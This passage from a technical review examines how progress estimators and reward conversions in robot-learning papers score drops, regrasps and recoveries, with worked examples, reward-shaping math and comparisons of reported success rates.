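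That explanation is plausible, but these results are averages over whole runs, and marked errors take up only about 2% to 3% of those runs. For the entire improvement to come from those frames, the score's average error on them would have to fall by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hardly possible. Most of the gain must therefore come from other frames. These could be frames after a mistake, if the median-based score stayed inaccurate for a long time. They could also be from ordinary stages that look alike, since the tasks differ in much more than their number of mistakes. Separate results for the 25 runs with mistakes and the 95 without would help settle this.

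Peak selection also looks less impressive in the comparison with SARM than it does from the 45% figure alone. On bottles, REMORA was far less accurate than SARM with the median and roughly as accurate with peak selection. REMORA's clearest advantage is its smoother scores, and it keeps most of that advantage with the median. A smooth score adds less noise to a reward based on score changes, but a score can also be smooth because it misses a drop in progress.

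The evidence for the memory itself comes only from the parcel task. Replacing it with four observations spread over 0.1, 1 or 3 seconds gave prediction errors of 1.49, 1.20 and 1.14, compared with 1.10 for the memory. Longer histories evidently help on this task, but the data contain so few mistakes that the comparison provides almost no information about scoring after a mistake.

### Keeping a written list of completed steps

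A model can also store its history as text. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces R²VLM, which receives four frames from the latest two to four seconds of video and its notes from the previous update. The notes list which steps of the task are complete and which remain. The model revises the notes, then estimates progress from the share of completed steps.

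The notes should work well for steps that leave no visible trace. Once they record that the robot has scanned a bottle, that entry can remain even if the robot later drops the bottle. But the model must also delete "bottle grasped" when the bottle falls, and its training includes no examples of this. The training videos show expert runs, and their progress labels depend on the largest number of steps completed so far, so the labels never decrease.

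The training data include stretches without progress. Zhang and colleagues pair some videos with a distractor instruction that shares only the first few steps with the task shown. After those steps, the progress label stays constant while the activity continues. This may teach the model that activity alone isn't progress, which is useful for stalls, but these examples don't cover lost progress.

R²VLM's average error was 2.19 percentage points on simulated household tasks, compared with 6.21 for a version of GVL fine-tuned on the same data. On first-person videos of people, R²VLM's error was 19.25 points and GVL's was 26.80. These test videos also come from expert demonstrations, so they don't show how the notes change after a drop. In one published rollout, a policy picks up a keychain instead of a red pen, and R²VLM gives no reward. The model evidently didn't record the wrong grasp as a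 completed step, but that is easier than retracting an entry that was correct when it was written.

Notes can also improve accuracy more than additional video does. Zhang and colleagues trained a variant that received the full video up to the current moment. It was less accurate than the version that used notes, and the gap grew as the videos got longer.

### Repeated insertions and edited failures

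*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds history to the estimator by Tan and colleagues, which compares a "before" and an "after" state. The new version also receives grids of up to nine earlier images. While a robot is working, these grids contain only frames from the run so far.

They tested the addition on a task in which a robot arm fits a block with four holes onto four pegs, four times in a row. The same views recur at different stages of the task. A policy learned from the estimator's rewards over 200 episodes, and a person stepped in when an action looked unsafe or likely to fail. The table shows how many of 80 insertions succeeded in the final evaluation.

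| Estimator's training | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 46 | 67 |
| Successful runs and edited failures | 50 | 71 |

Using execution history led to 21 more insertions in both comparisons. Xu and colleagues trained each policy only once, but the gain is large and consistent enough that it is unlikely to be luck. In *RoboValue*, however, the preview version of the model did poorly on tasks with recurring scenes, so the benefit may not extend to tasks in general.

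It also may not extend to retries. In this task, a third insertion deserves a higher score than the first because it follows two successes, but a third attempt after two failures does not. An estimator could do well on this task by counting passes over the pegs, but counting would also raise the score when a robot fails repeatedly.

The failures that the estimator trains on are edited images. Starting from a successful run, an image model removes the object from the gripper, swaps it for another, or puts it back after the robot has released it. If the original frame has a time label of $g$, the edited failure is worth $-g$. An estimator that learned these values exactly would score the dropped cup roughly as follows:

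- The robot holds the cup just short of the shelf: 0.80.
- The gripper is empty near the shelf, and the cup is back on the table: −0.80.
- The empty gripper returns to the cup: −0.20 if this still counts as a failure, or 0.20 if it counts as a normal approach.
- The robot regrasps the cup: 0.40.

The drop is clear, but the robot gets at least 0.60 for turning back, before it has touched the cup. So a useless attempt could earn credit, as with ReTVL.

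During training, the earlier images that accompany an edited failure frame come from the successful original run. After a real drop, the grids would show the cup falling and the arm turning back, which is unlike any history in the training data. The offline tests also use successful histories for edited failures. Adding history raised the average VOC from 0.967 to 0.986 across all test categories. For edited failures, however, some of that gain may come from images that show how far the original run had advanced, which a robot would not have during a real error.

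### Scoring during the run or afterwards

REMORA, R²VLM and the online version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 score events as they happen, so when the gripper closes around the cup again at 14 seconds, they have no later frames to show whether the grip will hold. The system in *ARS* (2026) scores recorded runs, so it can use later frames to check. In its example, a robot has to turn on a stove and put a pot on it. The score falls when the robot accidentally switches the stove off, then rises as the robot makes progress with the pot.

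When a robot grasps a cup, a live score shouldn't rise until the cup lifts, perhaps half a second after the fingers close. A score computed after the run can rise at the moment of the grasp, and stay flat if the grasp missed. This helps when developers weight recorded actions for training, because the credit goes to the action that made the progress. A monitor can't wait for the end of the run, which is why Wang and colleagues object to methods that need the full recording.

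Hindsight can also distort the score. Time labels, $t/T$, can be calculated only after the run ends, and they count a drop in a successful run as progress. A model that receives the whole recording could make a similar mistake by treating every event before a success as a step towards it. If two regrasps look identical until the cup lifts in one and slips in the other, a measure of the current task state should score them the same up to that point, but a retrospective score may favour the successful one from the start. The higher score helps a policy if the successful grasp was better in some way the camera missed, but only adds noise if the difference was luck.

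Scoring after a short delay might provide much of the benefit of seeing later frames. Two seconds would usually be enough to show whether a regrasped cup has left the table, and for many tasks a monitor could still intervene in time. Scoring the same recoveries live, after two seconds, and from the complete recording would show how much the later frames help.

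## How the score becomes credit for the retry, and what policies learn

The policy usually learns from changes in the score, whether an estimator scores a run live or afterwards. The table shows how much credit three kinds of score would give to each part of the 20-second run with the dropped cup.

| Score | Drop (8 to 9 s) | Regrasp (9 to 14 s) | Carrying and shelving (14 to 20 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
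| True progress | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Time label | +0.05 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| Highest progress so far | 0 | 0 | +0.20 |

If the score matches true progress, the regrasp restores a third of the score lost in the drop, and carrying the cup back to where it was before the drop restores the rest.

Time labels would give 0.25 to any five seconds of this run, even if the robot had stood still.

The third score never falls, and neither do R²VLM's training labels. The robot gets no penalty for the drop and no reward until progress passes 0.80 again at 18 seconds. It can get credit for a repair only if the score fell first, so an estimator that misses the drop also gives no reward for fixing it.

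### Adding changes in the score to the reward

Nie and colleagues use Event2Reward's score $p_t$ in reinforcement learning by adding a term to the ordinary reward for completing the task:

$$r_t^{\text{shaped}} = r_t^{\text{env}} + \beta\,[\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards worth less, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the term (1 by default). This is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). With $\beta = 1$, adding up the discounted terms over a run of $T$ steps cancels every score except the first and the last:

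$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t) = \gamma^T p_T - p_0.$$

Nie and colleagues set $p_T$ to zero when the task ends, so the total is $-p_0$ whether or not the robot dropped anything on the way. Suppose the robot acts five times per second, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and success gives a reward of 1. The drop lowers the robot's return only by delaying that reward, whose discounted value at the start is 0.61 in the clean 10-second run and 0.37 in the 20-second run.

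Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this kind of shaping doesn't change which policy is best, even if the score is wrong. Shaping does change when the policy receives feedback. With an accurate score, the policy receives a reward of about −0.60 at the drop and positive rewards during the repair, whereas without shaping the only sign of a drop is a late or missing success reward. A bad score can still slow learning a great deal, which matters because training on a robot usually stops long before the policy is optimal.

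Cao and colleagues use plain differences, $p_{t+1} - p_t$, discounted and summed over blocks of 20 actions. The next table compares conversions for a robot whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and returns to 0.8 fifty steps later, with $\gamma$ = 0.99. The last column shows what the robot would have received for holding the cup still over the same period.

| Conversion | At the drop | At the return | Discounted total | Holding still |
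|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | −0.602 | +0.592 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Plain differences | −0.600 | +0.600 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Plain differences, negative ones set to zero | 0 | +0.600 | +0.36 | 0 |

Under potential-based shaping, dropping and recovering the cup earns the same total reward as holding it still, counting the small negative reward at each step in between. With plain differences, the cycle is a net loss because the later gain is discounted: −0.60 + 0.60 × 0.605 = −0.24. At the $\gamma$ of 0.997 that Cao and colleagues use, the loss shrinks to 0.08.

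Neither conversion discourages the repair itself. Once the cup is on the table, getting the score back to 0.8 after 25 steps instead of 50 raises the discounted value of that recovery from 0.36 to 0.47 under plain differences.

### When failing again pays

The last conversion in the table is dangerous. A developer might set negative changes to zero because they look like noise, or to avoid discouraging exploration. Drops then carry no penalty and each recovery earns 0.60, so recovering from ten drops earns 6.0, while a clean run earns only 1.0.

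Discounting limits this but doesn't remove it. For a robot holding the cup just short of the shelf, an endless cycle of drops and recoveries is worth about 0.91, compared with about 0.2 for finishing the task. A success reward of 1 raises the value of finishing to about 1.1, which is more than the cycle is worth. But if the robot learns to recover in 25 steps, the cycle is worth about 2.0. So as a policy gets better at recovering, it can get more reward by dropping things on purpose.

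Ng, Harada and Russell describe a well-known precedent outside robot manipulation. An agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Scores can also rise falsely. The estimators in *RoboValue* often raised their scores after failed corrections, which could encourage useless attempts. The harm is limited if developers keep the negative changes in the score, because the score can't exceed 1 and the robot loses the credit from an attempt if the score falls back after a miss. This also limits the earlier concern that ReTVL's score rises at the start of every retry.

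Rewarding plain differences in the score leaves a small incentive for failed grasps, because the rise comes before the fall and is discounted less. If the score goes up by 0.3 as the gripper closes on air and comes back down ten steps later, the attempt earns about 0.03 more than waiting would. Potential-based shaping removes this incentive. Developers have less protection if they use the changes predicted by a model like VLAC directly as rewards, since nothing guarantees that those predictions cancel when the robot returns to the same state.

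Much of the research on recoveries can't show whether robot policies exploit scoring errors, because the policies learn from recorded actions and can't collect extra reward by failing again.

### Turning the score into training weights

With recorded data, developers can use the score to decide how strongly a policy should imitate each action. Qin and colleagues divide recordings into short chunks of actions and measure the change in score over each chunk, $r_t$. The weight is

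$$\alpha_t = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{r_t - (\mu - 2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\,0,\,1\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes across the dataset. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) An average chunk gets a weight of 0.5, and a chunk two standard deviations below average gets 0.

Suppose the data again consist of nine clean 10-second runs and the 20-second run with the drop, divided into one-second chunks. With true progress as the score, $\mu$ is 0.091 and $\sigma$ is 0.067. Progress rises by 0.04 per second during the regrasp, so each one-second chunk of it gets a weight of (0.04 + 0.044)/0.269 = 0.31.

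| One-second chunk | Change in true progress | Weight | Change in time label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the cup in a clean run | +0.10 | 0.53 | +0.10 | 0.62 |
| Drop | −0.60 | 0 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Regrasp | +0.04 | 0.31 | +0.05 | 0 |

Accurate scores remove the drop and keep the regrasp, but the regrasp gets less weight than ordinary carrying because it is slower. A chunk in which the robot stands still would get a weight of 0.16. Time labels give the entire 20-second run zero weight because all of it is slow compared with the clean runs, so the policy learns from neither the drop nor the regrasp. These figures leave out an additional rule that gives a weight of 1 to roughly the top fifth of the chunks that improve the score.

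A weight of 0 only means that the policy doesn't copy an action. Unlike a negative reward, it doesn't teach the policy to avoid that action.

Qin and colleagues also measured the weights that real estimators produce on held-out recordings of a human operator. They count a harmful chunk as kept if it receives any positive weight.

| Estimator | Average weight in successful runs | Average weight of recoveries after a retry | Harmful chunks kept |
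|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.54 | 0.50 | 70% |
| Robometer | 0.85 | 0.43 | 90% |
| RECAP-Value | 0.72 | 0.44 | 74% |
| ReTVL | 0.77 | 0.64 | 21% |

This is perhaps the most direct measurement of how much credit recoveries receive. With Robometer, a policy would imitate recoveries about half as strongly as successful runs overall, and would keep nearly all of the harmful actions. ReTVL narrows that gap and removes most of the harmful actions. In a separate measurement, the average weight of bad actions was 0.11 with ReTVL and 0.54 with RECAP-Value.

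### Rules that barely reward a repair

Even an accurate score can give a recovery little credit if the conversion is too coarse. Cao and colleagues give each action, which lasts a thirtieth of a second, a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0. For human actions, the weight is 1 if progress rises by more than 0.0035 subtasks and 0 if it falls by more than 0.0013. Applied to Grana's own training target for the dropped screw, these thresholds give the following weights:

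- The first insertion attempt, up to the slip, gains 0.00353 subtasks per action and gets a weight of 1.
- The slip loses 0.88 subtasks in one step and gets 0.
- The trip to the empty hole with the drill neither gains nor loses progress and gets 0.5.
- The regrasp and second insertion gain 0.00338 subtasks per action and also get 0.5.

The policy would therefore imitate the repair no more strongly than the pointless trip with the drill, and half as strongly as the attempt that lost the screw. For a policy's own actions, the upper threshold is higher (0.005) and the lower one is lower (−0.002), so everything except the slip would get a weight of 0.5. Grana's predictions vary around the targets, so the actual weights would be less uniform. But a drop that happens in one frame can still remove only a very short piece of the recording, which may not include the action that caused it.

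RECAP, the method behind π*0.6, scores an action by its advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted. Amin and colleagues mark actions as good if their advantage exceeds a threshold, train the policy with this mark as an extra input, and then set the input to "good" when the robot is working.

For a countdown, the advantage is the reduction in expected remaining time minus the time the action took. In the same set of ten runs, the average time to success is 2.9 seconds just before the drop, 9.2 seconds with the cup on the table and 6.9 seconds at a grasp. The drop took one second, so its advantage is 2.9 − 9.2 − 1 = −7.3 seconds. The regrasp also has a negative advantage, 9.2 − 6.9 − 5 = −2.7 seconds, because it took five seconds and the same step takes two in a clean run.

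With a threshold of zero, the policy would learn to treat this regrasp as a bad action. A value function that accounts for the arm's distance from the cup would predict a longer wait and penalize the regrasp less. RECAP also marks human corrections as good regardless of their advantage. This applies to an operator's slow regrasp, but not to one by the policy itself.

### Credit around human interventions

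Human help complicates credit further. If an operator rescues a failing policy and the run succeeds, the success reward also raises the estimated value of the actions that made the rescue necessary. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* presents PACT, a method that takes some of this credit away:

1. After each run with an intervention, a progress model trained on 20 demonstrations looks for a fall of more than 0.045 within four steps. The bad segment ends after three consecutive rises in the score, or just before the operator takes over.
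2. At the takeover, PACT compares two estimates from the critic, the network that predicts future reward. One is for the operator's action and the other is for the action the policy would have chosen. If the second is higher, the difference $A$ indicates that the critic is too optimistic about the policy.
3. For each action in the bad segment, PACT lowers the critic's training target by
$$A\,\exp\left(-3\,\frac{t_r - t}{t_r - t_a}\right),$$
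where $t_a$ and $t_r$ are the start and end of the segment.

Suppose the critic values the policy's action at 0.50 and the operator's at 0.40, so $A$ is 0.10. The target falls by 0.005 at the start of the segment, 0.022 halfway through and 0.10 at the end, while the operator's recovery keeps its normal credit.

This assigns blame and credit sensibly, provided the progress model detects the mistake. The model learns from time labels on demonstrations, so it could miss the same mistakes as other estimators trained that way. A second part of PACT pulls the policy directly towards the operator's action and away from its own.

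On five real-robot tasks, PACT averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, an existing method for reinforcement learning with human interventions. The share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. On an insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method and 60% without the progress model and the correction to the critic. This suggests that the correction matters, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials. Because the test removed both parts together, lowering the critic's targets for the last second before every intervention, without a progress model, might have worked just as well.

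*Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) presents GR-BC, a method that calculates progress without training an estimator. GR-BC takes a state every half second from demonstrations and from policy rollouts with human interventions. It connects successive states in each run, and connects states from different runs if they look alike in all three camera views and the gripper is open in both or closed in both. It then searches backwards from the successful endings to find the shortest known path to success from each state.

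For the cup, the shortest path takes 2 seconds from just short of the shelf, 8 from the table and 6 from the grasp. Dividing each time by 10 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.80, 0.20 and 0.40, the true values in the example. The delay in the run with the drop doesn't affect these scores, because the search uses the shortest time, whereas a countdown would learn the average. But if an empty, closed gripper near the shelf looks enough like one holding a cup to be matched with it, the score won't register the drop.

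A one-second chunk gets no weight if progress rises by 0.002 or less, or if it dips by more than 0.03 on the way. Otherwise, for a gain of $\Delta$, the weight is

$$w = 1 + 0.5\tanh(20\Delta).$$

This gives 1.33 for a second of the regrasp and 1.48 for a second of clean carrying, so the repair counts almost as much as normal work. But the rule excludes useful setbacks. If a robot puts down a badly held lace to adjust its grip, as in *GR-RL*, the dip in score would remove that chunk from training.

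GR-BC's score fell in 92% of 100 marked stretches where the robot made a mistake or drifted off course during a successful run. The figures were 69% for Robometer, 59% for Robo-Dopamine, 48% for SARM and 0% for ReWiND, which Li and colleagues trained or adapted for comparison. The test runs were already part of GR-BC's graph, so its 92% doesn't show how well it would score new runs. Robometer did much better here than in Qin and colleagues' test, where its score fell before only 8.6% of retries. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on each task and compared scores at the start and end of each mistake, so the correction didn't have to follow within a second.

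GR-BC also produced the best policies on all four assembly tasks. When inserting a graphics card, its policy succeeded 92% of the time after three rounds, compared with 63% for unweighted imitation of the same kind of data. A policy weighted by a SARM-style estimator trained on time labels also did worse than GR-BC, but it used a different weighting formula, so the scores may not explain the whole difference.

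### Success rates of the trained policies

The table compares policies trained with recovery-aware scores against alternatives on real robots. It combines tasks of the same kind for Qin and colleagues and for Nie and colleagues.

| Tasks | Alternative | Success with alternative | Success with recovery-aware score | Trials per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, ReTVL | RECAP-Value weights | 63% | 80% | 80 |
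| Three insertion tasks, Event2Reward | Robometer reward | 37.8% | 60.0% | 180 |
| Three manipulation tasks, Event2Reward | Robometer reward | 81.7% | 90.0% | 180 |
| Airplane assembly, Grana, first round | No weights | 42% | 58% | 12 |
| Car assembly, Grana, first round | No weights | 42% | 58% | 12 |
| Airplane assembly, Grana, second round | No weights | 50% | 75% | 12 |
| Car assembly, Grana, second round | No weights | 42% | 67% | 12 |
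| Star insertion, Grana | Best competing reward | 50.0% | 65.0% | 20 |
| Tube transfer, Grana | Best competing reward | 41.7% | 66.7% | 12 |

All of these figures are final success rates, so a higher one could come from fewer mistakes, better repairs or both.

Qin and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison, because the two policies in the table learned from the same human recordings with the same weighting formula and differed only in the value model. ReTVL led by three or four runs on each task. A lead that small on one task would be weak evidence, but the overall difference of 64 successes to 50 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Imitation without weights succeeded in 33 of 80 trials, so even RECAP-Value's less accurate scores helped considerably.

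This is good evidence that better scores around retries produce better policies. But ReTVL also gave much less weight to the mistakes, so the improvement may not have come from crediting the recoveries. Training a policy with ReTVL's weights for harmful chunks and RECAP-Value's lower weights for recoveries would separate the two effects. Starting the trained policies just after a missed grasp, as *LIBERO-RECOVER* does in simulation, would show whether they had learned to recover from it.

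### Learning by trial and error with Event2Reward

In Nie and colleagues' experiments, the policy makes new mistakes and recoveries during training, and the score determines the reward for them. On the real robots, they trained each method for 30 minutes per task, repeated the training three times, and tested each resulting policy in 20 episodes. Policies rewarded only for task success averaged 23.3% success on the insertion tasks and 66.7% on the manipulation tasks.

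Event2Reward's advantage is clearest on insertion, where a robot can spend a long time pushing a plug against the edge of a socket. This suggests recognising stalls may matter as much as recognising recoveries. In one further training run per method, a plug-insertion policy reached ten consecutive successes after 15 minutes with Event2Reward and about 45 minutes with only the success reward.

They also tested 40 simulated tasks from LIBERO's four suites, with five training runs per task. The table shows average success in percent.

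| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 36.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 26.8 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 31.7 |
| Robometer | 34.0 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 40.9 |
| Event2Reward | 46.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 |

Event2Reward beat the next-best reward by 10 to 14 points on every suite. On the Goal suite, adding Robometer's score to the reward lowered success by 10 points compared with using no score. In theory, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but these policies had only 200,000 steps to learn, and misleading rewards can waste many of them. The results don't show whether the misleading rewards came from drops, stalls or ordinary progress.

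These comparisons don't isolate the effect of how recoveries are scored either, because Event2Reward and Robometer have different underlying models and different earlier training data, although both were trained on the same examples of the target tasks. The controlled experiment described earlier isolates the effect of Event2Reward's local comparisons as a whole, but not the effect of the ones for recoveries.

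### Learning from imperfect successes with Grana

In each round, Grana's weighted policies succeeded in only two or three more runs per assembly task than the unweighted ones. Overall, they succeeded in 31 of 48 assembly trials, compared with 21 of 48 without weights, which is encouraging but not conclusive. In the first round, policies weighted by SARM2 succeeded 33% of the time on the airplane and 42% on the car, no better than the unweighted policies. SARM2 learned from the same targets as Grana, so this comparison tests how accurately each model predicts those targets, not whether resetting progress after a drop is the right rule.

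In the second round, the new training data consisted of 12 successful policy rollouts per task, so success and failure labels couldn't have distinguished between them. Any benefit from the weights had to come from differences in speed or quality within the data. But Cao and colleagues do not report how many of these rollouts contained a drop and a repair. The gain may come mostly from giving less weight to hesitation, especially since their thresholds give slow recoveries little credit.

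The two offline reinforcement learning tasks, star insertion and tube transfer, used plain differences in score as rewards on 50 and 45 recorded policy rollouts, respectively. On each task, this reward beat the best competing reward by three runs.

RECAP's published results, described earlier, don't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding mistakes and how much from repairing them faster, either. The training also included human corrections, which may have taught the policy to recover even if the value function gave the policy's own recoveries low scores.

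A score can also help a robot in trouble without being used to assign credit. In a tractor-assembly test, Cao and colleagues used Grana to monitor a policy that can generate short videos of what its actions would do. If progress stopped rising or the policy seemed to skip a subtask, the robot paused, compared four action sequences, and carried out the one whose predicted final image scored highest.

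From the same ten starting layouts, the policy completed two assemblies without this planning and nine with it. The failures without planning included dropped wheels and reaching for the drill before a wheel was in place. The gain from planning is much larger than any of the weighted policies achieved, although the robot needs extra time to plan. Cao and colleagues didn't compare Grana's choices with random ones, so part of the gain may come from trying something different when the robot is stuck.
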